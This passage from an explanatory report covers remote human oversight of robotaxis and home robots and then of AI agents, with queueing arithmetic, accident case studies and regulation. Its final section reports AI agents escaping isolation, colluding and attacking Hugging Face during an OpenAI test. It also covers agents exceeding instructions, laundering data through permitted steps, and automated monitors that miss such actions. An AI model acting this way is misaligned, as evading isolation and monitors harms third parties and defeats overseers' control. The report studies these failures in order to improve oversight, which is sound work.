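| 10 minutes | Almost none | 95% |
| 5 minutes | About 15 seconds | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 35% |
| 1 minute | 4.2 minutes | 17% |

Requests nearly double from the first row to the second with little noticeable effect, but by the third row the fleet almost stops. Once every operator is busy, extra requests only lengthen the queue. This may be why Waymo's cars got through the afternoon without much trouble and then jammed within an hour, although the company has not published the request counts that would confirm it. The real surge was milder than the one in the last row, where operators would handle 8,400 requests an hour and nearly every robot would wait more than two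 minutes per request.

An hour like this barely changes an annual average. If the same 70 operators are busy 10% of the time for the rest of the year, they answer about 7.3 million requests. One hour with 4.2-minute waits would raise the year's average wait by 0.3 seconds. Even a report on the longest 1% of waits could miss the surge, because it accounts for only about 0.1% of the year's requests. A regulator would need the figures for the worst hour in each city.

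When cities share a pool of operators, a surge of requests in one city can also delay help in another. If all 70 operators are helping cars in San Francisco, a car that needs help in Phoenix has to wait unless the company keeps some operators in reserve.

The queue can also make it harder for operators to refuse. In this example, if every operator took 10 seconds longer to look at the scene, each robot would wait about 1 minute 45 seconds longer. Refusing a request leaves the car in the junction and probably puts it back in the queue. A conscientious operator could therefore feel pressure to approve quickly, even if nobody told them to hurry.

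### Waymo's fix

Cummings calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. In the example with one minute between requests, the company would need about 267 operators to prevent a lasting queue, nearly 200 more than it had on duty. The extra operators would have to be trained and able to start within minutes, but in most weeks they would have nothing to do.

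Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of requests. An internal alert now goes off when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and staff can then mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars need fewer confirmations to cross. This is a much better use of people, because one decision replaces thousands of nearly identical ones. The company says it has also improved staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not give the city supervisors any numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

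The change removes a human check, so its safety depends on whether that check prevented mistakes. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is reassuring about the whole system, but agents confirmed some of those crossings, so the figure does not show how well the cars would have done alone. Waymo could test this by counting in its records how often an agent correctly told a car not to go. If that almost never happened, the confirmations mostly caused delay, as Riggs suspects. He argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer.

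Knowing about a blackout does not help a car in other kinds of emergency. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. Heavy rain in November stalled several more Waymos, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Neither account shows that remote agents were overloaded. Human drivers also get stuck in crowds and floods, but they do not need an answer from a control centre before they can move.

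The mayor has asked the state to make companies show through tests that their cars can handle large events. Koopman wants similar proof for an earthquake, which could damage roads, power and phone networks at the same time. According to the same Reuters report, he and Cummings think robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A suitable test would send the agents on duty an unannounced burst of simulated requests and time their answers. The company could run it with parked cars and raise the number of requests until the waits became unacceptable.

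### When the software is the shared cause

At least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026. A mass stoppage is a different problem for remote staff if the cause is the fleet's own software or servers rather than something in the city.

A blackout or flood affects a limited area. Cars in other cities still work, agents elsewhere can help, and the emergency services know what is happening. The stopped cars are also in working order, so they can act on a remote agent's answer when it comes. This is why most of Waymo's stops in San Francisco ended without a tow truck.

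A software fault can reach every car that runs the same version, in every city, within minutes. If the fault is in the path-planning software, a remote agent's advice may be useless. If it is in the company's servers, the agents may lose their screens when the cars lose their guidance. Extra agents would help little in either case, so the company would need people on the street who can move the cars.

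The cars may also all make the same mistake without asking for help, as the three Waymos may have done when they entered the same freeway closure. Operators then receive no requests and have no reason to suspect a problem.

On the other hand, a company has more control over its software than over the power grid. It can install an update on a few dozen cars and wait several days before sending it to the rest. If the update is faulty, the company can restore the old version, provided the cars can still receive it. Gradual updates protect against new faults but not against old ones that appear only in unusual conditions, which may go unnoticed in every car for years.

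### Fewer requests or more cars

Optimists expect the number of requests per car to fall faster than fleets grow, because a software improvement reaches every car and a larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner, which lets engineers address them sooner. In its January filing, Waymo made a related argument against a required response time for customer support. It wrote that staffing and response times may vary as the fleet grows and the cars become able to handle harder problems without help.

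InsideEVs, which published Hogan's account of the November recall, has also reported a plan by Waymo to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If Waymo kept 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 286 cars. To keep the agents as busy as they were in February 2026, requests per car would have to fall by a factor of

*20,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 6.7*

Requests per mile would have to halve about every eight months. Waymo says they have fallen "materially", which fits that rate or a much slower one. The closest public comparison is Motional, where the share of remote interactions caused by unusual static obstacles halved about once a year. But that share can fall more slowly than the number of obstacle-related requests, so Motional's figure doesn't rule out halving every eight months.

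Waymo doesn't have to stay at 70 agents. With 467, it would have the same ratio as in February and pay no more per car. The sevenfold fall is necessary only if the company wants to grow without hiring, which both the optimists' case and the business case for robotaxis support.

Critics reply that the remaining requests will be harder because engineers fix common, simple problems first. An agent may need ten seconds to answer a request about a parked lorry but several minutes for a crash scene. If the average request took twice as long, requests per car would have to fall more than thirteenfold to keep the workload of 70 agents the same.

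This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. An Austin police officer quoted by GSMinfo says robotaxis don't always cause problems, but when they do, the problems are much more complicated than with a human driver. In the same article, Cummings says robotaxi delays in San Francisco take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Neither statement shows a trend, and both concern incidents that reached city staff, which are probably worse than most requests to Waymo's agents.

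Expanding into new cities makes cars ask for help more often, which counteracts improvements in software. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August, Waymo was running cars in 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. Suppose half of the 20,000 cars drive in new cities and ask for help as often as the average car did in February. Those 10,000 cars would produce 3.3 times February's requests, even if the other half never asked for help.

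Waymo could settle much of this by publishing requests per 1,000 miles, average agent time per request, and the number of agents on duty for each city every quarter. If agent time per 1,000 miles falls faster than mileage grows, the optimists are right about ordinary days.

They could still be wrong about emergencies. The ordinary request rate reflects roadworks and parked lorries, while the size of a surge depends on how many cars are in the affected area and what they do. If the number of cars caught in a blackout grew in step with the fleet, the 800 in the earlier example would become about 5,300. With 70 operators and one minute between requests, each car would get an answer about every 38 minutes. A company that has cut its staff because requests are rare on normal days has fewer people per car in an emergency. Growth without hiring is therefore safe only if the cars can clear the road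 by themselves during a surge.

### Surges in the home

A stalled humanoid doesn't block an ambulance or a humanoid in a neighboring home, which removes one way in which San Francisco's jam got worse. Homes with robots are also still so scattered that a local blackout would affect few of them. But the blackout would probably also cut off those homes' Wi-Fi, so the company would lose contact with the robots instead of receiving a queue of requests. A robot holding a pan would then have to handle it without remote help.

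Software updates are a bigger risk for home robots than local events, because a bad update can reach every home. If one made 1,000 robots fail at their next chore, and 20 operators needed three minutes for each, the last robot would wait two and a half hours. The order matters a great deal, because a robot that has left a hob on needs help much sooner than one that has stopped while holding a shirt. Dispatch software could put the dangerous cases first, but only if the robots correctly report what they were doing when they failed.

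Demand for remote help will also peak at certain times, even when no fault causes it. Many households want the dishes done after dinner, so a company that staffs for the daily average will be short of people at eight in the evening. 1X can avoid some of this by scheduling its Experts in advance, but it can't schedule help for a robot that unexpectedly gets stuck halfway through a chore.

On-site help will be harder to arrange for home robots than it was for the stalled Waymos in San Francisco, which crews and tow trucks could drive to. A company that cannot fix a home robot remotely has to send someone to a locked house or talk the owner through the repair by phone. Outsiders are also less likely to learn of a widespread failure. In San Francisco, residents filmed the stalled cars, dispatchers logged their calls, and California had already defined a reportable stop. If a thousand humanoids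 stopped in their owners' homes at the same time, each owner would see only one, and the company might be the only one to know that the others had stopped too.

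## Who is held responsible when the fallback fails

When requests for help surge, an operator may rush an answer and cause a crash, even though the company decided how many operators to put on duty. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the public tends to blame the operator in such cases. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

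### How blame reaches the nearest person

One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Their mistake was serious, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

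The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it set off the warning again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

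Elish traces the shift in blame partly to rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the software controls. Regulators also certify an autopilot separately from the people who use it. An autopilot that gives the pilot the required time to take control has worked as specified, so only the pilot can have failed. A robot maker could make the same argument about a humanoid that requested human takeover one second before it fell.

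Elish is writing about public perception, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they show that blame can shift to operators but not how often it does. She does not claim that operators are blameless, that automation makes flying more dangerous, or that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for example, the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators had seen no sign of a malfunction, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

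### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the street (KPBS, 2019). The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The table draws on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

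| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | It recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
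| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber also made the software wait one second before any emergency braking, during which it did not alert the operator. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely.

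Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. A rough calculation supports this. Full braking from 44 mph takes about 22 metres, so a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about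 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. Herzberg had been in the road for at least 5.6 seconds.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked its video of the remaining operators.

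The consequences were uneven. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona suspended the company's tests. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with Volvo's emergency braking switched on and two operators in each car, and later sold its self-driving business to Aurora. Arizona received recommendations from the NTSB but no penalty.

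The crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, so she had more control than the definition allows. Most of the investigation's findings about the cause also concern Uber rather than her. But within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez. Nobody who designed the braking rule or removed the second operator was prosecuted.

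### When the operator is somewhere else

A remote operator has less control than Vasquez had. Suppose Uber's software had alerted a remote operator as soon as it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. With Waymo's median link delays and the shortest average reaction time in the takeover studies, a brake command would have reached the car at most 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. A law that made the operator responsible for preventing the collision would create a moral crumple zone in the full sense.

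An operator who joins for a few seconds is also unlikely to make Vasquez's mistake of looking away for much of a trip. The typical error is a wrong answer, like the one about the school bus, and some wrong answers are inevitable. Suppose a company staffs 70 desks around the clock in three shifts, and each operator answers 200 requests a shift with 99.9% accuracy. They give about 15,000 wrong answers a year. If one in 10,000 of these injures someone, there are about three injuries every two years. The operators involved are no more careless than their colleagues, so firing them would not make the service safer. Halving the error rate with better camera views or more time per answer would halve the injuries.

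Distance may also protect operators from blame. A car's successive requests may go to different people, some of whom are contractors or work in another country, and the news has no video of a horrified driver to show. After the school bus incident, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised Waymo, not the agent in Michigan. Blame could instead fall on someone closer to the robot. Elish suggests this may have happened to drivers who rear-ended Google's cautious test cars. In a home, it could happen to an owner who gave an operator permission to start a chore.

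Who is held responsible depends heavily on who holds the evidence. After a remote failure, the company has the operator's video, the software's estimates and the time of each message. It could release evidence of the operator's mistake and withhold the rest. In its reports on its remote-driving crashes, for example, Tesla states that an operator was in control but doesn't explain why the car hit something.

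A regulator could test Elish's idea by recording what the remote operator could see in each incident, how long they had to act and whether they could refuse, then comparing these records with whom the company disciplined and what it changed. If companies punish operators who had no time to act as often as those who had plenty, they are not assigning blame according to how much control the operator had.

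### The case for a named person

Operators do sometimes cause harm, as in Tesla's remote-driving crashes, so a rule that always excused them would also be unfair. Even Markey (2026), who wants much tighter regulation, told NHTSA that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

Clear duties can make people more careful before anything goes wrong. A pilot who could lose their licence has a good reason to refuse an unsafe flight, and the licence gives that refusal some weight with the airline. An operator with similar standing could refuse to cover more robots than they can handle. Mackworth's experiments suggest that duties would do less to stop attention fading during a long watch.

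A named operator also makes it easier to establish what happened, but victims do not need the operator to pay, because an employer is usually liable for harm its employees negligently cause at work and has more money. Bryant Walker Smith went further at a Senate hearing in February 2026. "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," he said, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026) reported that he also warned that arbitration often favours developers and takes place in secret. A passenger, unlike a pedestrian, may have agreed to arbitration in an app's terms of service.

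These arguments support giving operators duties they can actually perform, while the company answers for staffing, equipment and compensation.

### Rules for remote operators

Germany comes closest to that arrangement. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal-risk condition by itself. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025 as a five-year trial, allows remote driving and treats the remote operator as the driver.

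The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company legally responsible for how a car drives itself. For trips without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator, normally also a company, must detect and respond to problems. The government was aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, covers mobile machines that work without constant human control, such as driverless factory vehicles.

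| Rule | Who answers for harm | What the operator must be able to do | Staffing, delay and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's revised regulations | Companies and individuals, under ordinary negligence and product law | Communicate with the car and its passengers, after training | 30 seconds to answer emergency services, wider reporting of stalled cars, no fixed staffing ratio |
| Germany, technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault, and the supervisor if negligent | Switch off the vehicle, approve manoeuvres, contact passengers | No fixed ratio or delay limit, but the keeper must log delays and approvals |
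| Germany, remote driving | The keeper, and the remote person as driver | Drive the vehicle | Authorities approve each operating area |
| UK Act | The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault | Detect and respond to problems, through the licensed company | Left largely to later regulations |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer for compliance, with compensation under other laws | See the machine's surroundings, stop and start it, move it to safety | No fixed ratio or delay limit |
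| Markey's planned bill | No liability rule announced | Meet qualification standards | Standards for delay and location, and reporting duties |

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper must store data whenever a supervisor intervenes, including the delay on the link, and the federal vehicle authority can request it. This data includes much of what the American companies refused to give Markey, though it goes to an authority and not to the public. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, which protects both the supervisor and the victim.

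The UK Act creates criminal offences for companies and senior managers who withhold or falsify safety information, so responsibility can extend beyond the remote operator. It does not settle the legal position of remote drivers. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in 2023 that remote drivers should not face prosecution for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

Under the EU regulation, an autonomous machine must not run when its supervisory function is off, and it must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. The supervisor can still be blamed if the machine fails without giving an alert.

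Since July 2026, California law has let police send a notice of a traffic violation to the company behind a driverless car. The revised regulations, which the DMV first proposed in April 2025, treat remote driving and remote assistance separately.

Markey's bill is the least certain of these. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the bill would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and link delay, along with "robust reporting requirements". Donnelly writes on a personal blog that proposed legislation would cap the number of vehicles per operator and require a local driving licence. A cap would be easy to check, but a limit on the longest waits would work better for cars that need different amounts of help.

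### Proposed disclosure rules

An earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would reveal some of the missing intervention rates. Senator Edward J. Markey introduced it in January 2026, and his office says it would make companies report miles driven and unplanned stops. The bill's text counts stops in a traffic lane where the car cannot proceed without "retrieval, manual intervention, or the assistance of a remote operator".

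That would cover many of the stops in the San Francisco blackout. It would not count advice to a moving car, and a company could argue that a car asking only for confirmation was able to proceed. The bill would therefore show how often cars get stuck, but not how often a person's answer changed what a car did.

Two other proposals overlap with state rules. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards that keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would override state restrictions on autonomous vehicles and create a national crash database. States could no longer demand crash reports that the database already covers, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). A single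 database would make companies easier to compare, but it could miss a wrong answer that caused no crash.

### Home humanoids

None of these vehicle rules covers a humanoid in a home. The EU Machinery Regulation might, but it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. A maker could argue that a laundry-folding robot with Wi-Fi is such an appliance.

General product law still requires American makers to promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. That duty covers defects in the product, so a maker might not report an injury it attributes to an operator's mistake. It also doesn't set a training standard for operators or limit how many robots each one covers.

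The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, gives more protection to someone hurt by a home robot. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A family whose child was scalded during a remote session could therefore seek the robot's logs and the operator's video to find out whether the operator had time to prevent the spill.

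## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that runs commands, edits files and uses accounts to carry out a task. Many companies supervise agents much as Waymo supervises its cars. The software works by itself until it reaches a step that needs permission, and then a person who may have been doing something else has to decide whether to allow it.

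### Robots and software agents compared

| | Robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | A humanoid falls in about a second, whether or not anyone has answered | A command can take effect in a fraction of a second, but software can hold it until someone answers |
| Number per person | About 43 cars per remote operator at Waymo | Potentially thousands, because copies are cheap |
| Is a stop safe? | Usually for a car at the kerb, often not for a humanoid with full hands | Usually, unless it interrupts a half-finished change |
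| Does it know when to ask? | Not reliably, especially in unfamiliar places | Not reliably, though some agents ask more often on harder tasks |
| Can the harm be undone? | Not if someone is hurt | Often for a deleted file with a backup, but not for a leaked password |

Agents are easier to oversee than robots in some ways. A paused agent doesn't fall over or block an ambulance. The company can log the exact text of every command and try the agent on a copy of a database before letting it change the real one. Many mistakes are also reversible. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged each action in isolation.

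In other ways, agents are harder to oversee than robots. An agent can delete a thousand files before a person has read the first line of the log. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes, all with the same flaw, whereas a thousand humanoid robots take much longer to build. Bystanders also can't see an agent misusing an account, whereas residents see and film stalled Waymos.

Frequent checks limit how many agents one person can oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If ten steps take two minutes and each check takes 30 seconds, the fan-out formula gives five agents per person. Longer runs would raise that number, but only if the agents ask for help when they need it.

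Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can partly recognize when it is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not ask at the right moments. As with robots, a count of requests leaves out the failures where the system never asked.

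### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

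One person reading every message as it arrived, day and night, would have had about six seconds for each. In the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people needed longer than that to work out where the cars were in a simple road scene.

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about earlier agent activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
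| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal system offline |
| July 7 | Tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about unexpected agent behaviour |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that links the attack to its own agents |

(Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to July 9 and counted about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).)

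OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended. Stopping the agents would have been easy, since they were taking a test and no customer depended on them, but nobody with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, though nobody can be sure that stopping the June test would have prevented the July attack.

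Finding every copy also took time. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main family of models, but they found and shut down another version on July 29. A company needs an up-to-date list of its running agents before it can count on stopping them.

These agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident does not show how often a customer's agent would do something similar. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess the company's response, so the account of the alerts comes from OpenAI.

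### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but a plan also gives them more to disagree about.

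In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, a research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is a more likely explanation than the vigilance decrement, because the command stayed on the screen until the tester answered. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even so, real users could do much better than the 13.6% refusal rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

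People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, writing that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

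People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interventions are useful, but they don't show that people notice dangerous actions. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

Users have reasons other than trust for saying yes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports had both problems.)

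### Reviewers who know they are reviewing

People also miss errors when reviewing is their main task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse. A remote operator has the same problem if they didn't see what happened in the minute before the robot called for help.

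With an ordinary request, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. With a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, and with a display that also connected those steps to the pending action, 24%. Most of the improvement came from having the history, and the extra benefit of the connected display was statistically uncertain. The added information also took time to read, raising the median decision time from 16 seconds with the ordinary request to 33 seconds with the connected display.

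In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28% of these hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. When they missed a fault, they rated their certainty 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop suggests that planting a fault once a month would do little to keep reviewers alert.

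Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display with 12 people. They found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that setting rules in advance gave less protection than approving every action, in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. Their rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the agent's actions that went beyond its instructions than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140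 rules, and then mostly said yes when the agent asked.

### Design lessons from robots

An Aurora truck that gets no reply pulls over by itself. The equivalent for an agent is to treat silence as a no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar safeguard. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if it has no way to ask anyone. Stopping is not always harmless, because an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new system may leave neither system usable. An agent should therefore check that it can reverse a change before starting it, just as a robot should check that it can put a pan back before lifting it.

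A faulty update or a failed online service could make thousands of agents ask for help at once. The queue would do less damage than the one in San Francisco, because waiting agents don't block a road. The greater danger is that an overloaded reviewer approves requests in bulk. A company therefore needs trained people on call who can pause a group of agents with one decision, much as Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Those people also need clear rules for when to pause agents, as the response to the June 27 alert suggests.

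As with home robots, requests should go to people in order of possible harm. An agent's reviewer should see a request to permanently delete a file before a request to read one. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the user could undo the action. Fewer requests would also give people time for the kind of review that takes 33 seconds.

Anthropic has published approval and interruption rates for its own product, which is more than the seven vehicle companies gave Senator Markey. These rates don't measure how often a person's refusal prevented harm, or how much harm followed actions that a person approved or that the agent took without asking. Without those figures, a drop in interruptions could mean either a better agent or a less attentive user.

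Some limits should work even if nobody is watching. A force limit in a robot's hand protects people no matter who controls the robot, and no agent can delete backups through an account that lacks permission to do so. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. But the agents in the July incident got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't remove all protection.

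### Automated monitors as first reviewers

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve most of an agent's actions, and it opposes rules requiring approval of every one because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits commercially from longer unattended runs, but the independent studies also found that people approve many unsafe actions. The alternative is for an automated monitor to check every action and call a person only for exceptions.

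Some arithmetic shows the appeal. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that need checking, and ten are dangerous. At 16 seconds each, checking them all would take a person about 45 hours. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. At those rates, it would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person could review all 48 in under half an hour, even at 33 seconds each. (Auto mode sends far fewer to a person, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.)

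The other two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen. If the company ran a hundred times as many agents, about 170 dangerous actions a day would go ahead unseen. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

A monitor also has to call for a human at the right time. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the code's history. A robotaxi that detects cones and drives past them anyway makes a similar mistake, since better perception alone would not prevent it.

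Adding a human reviewer behind the monitor may not help much, because people can miss the same dangerous commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them.

Making the monitor independent of the agent should help, as the separate wheel sensors did in the Cruise crash. Auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval of an action. However, auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, and the two may miss some of the same problems.

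Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where the data in each file came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions directly, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. These results strongly support automated checks, but the researchers point out that a violation the monitor misses never reaches the human reviewer.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39% of the first system's work and 30% of the second's, probably because the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

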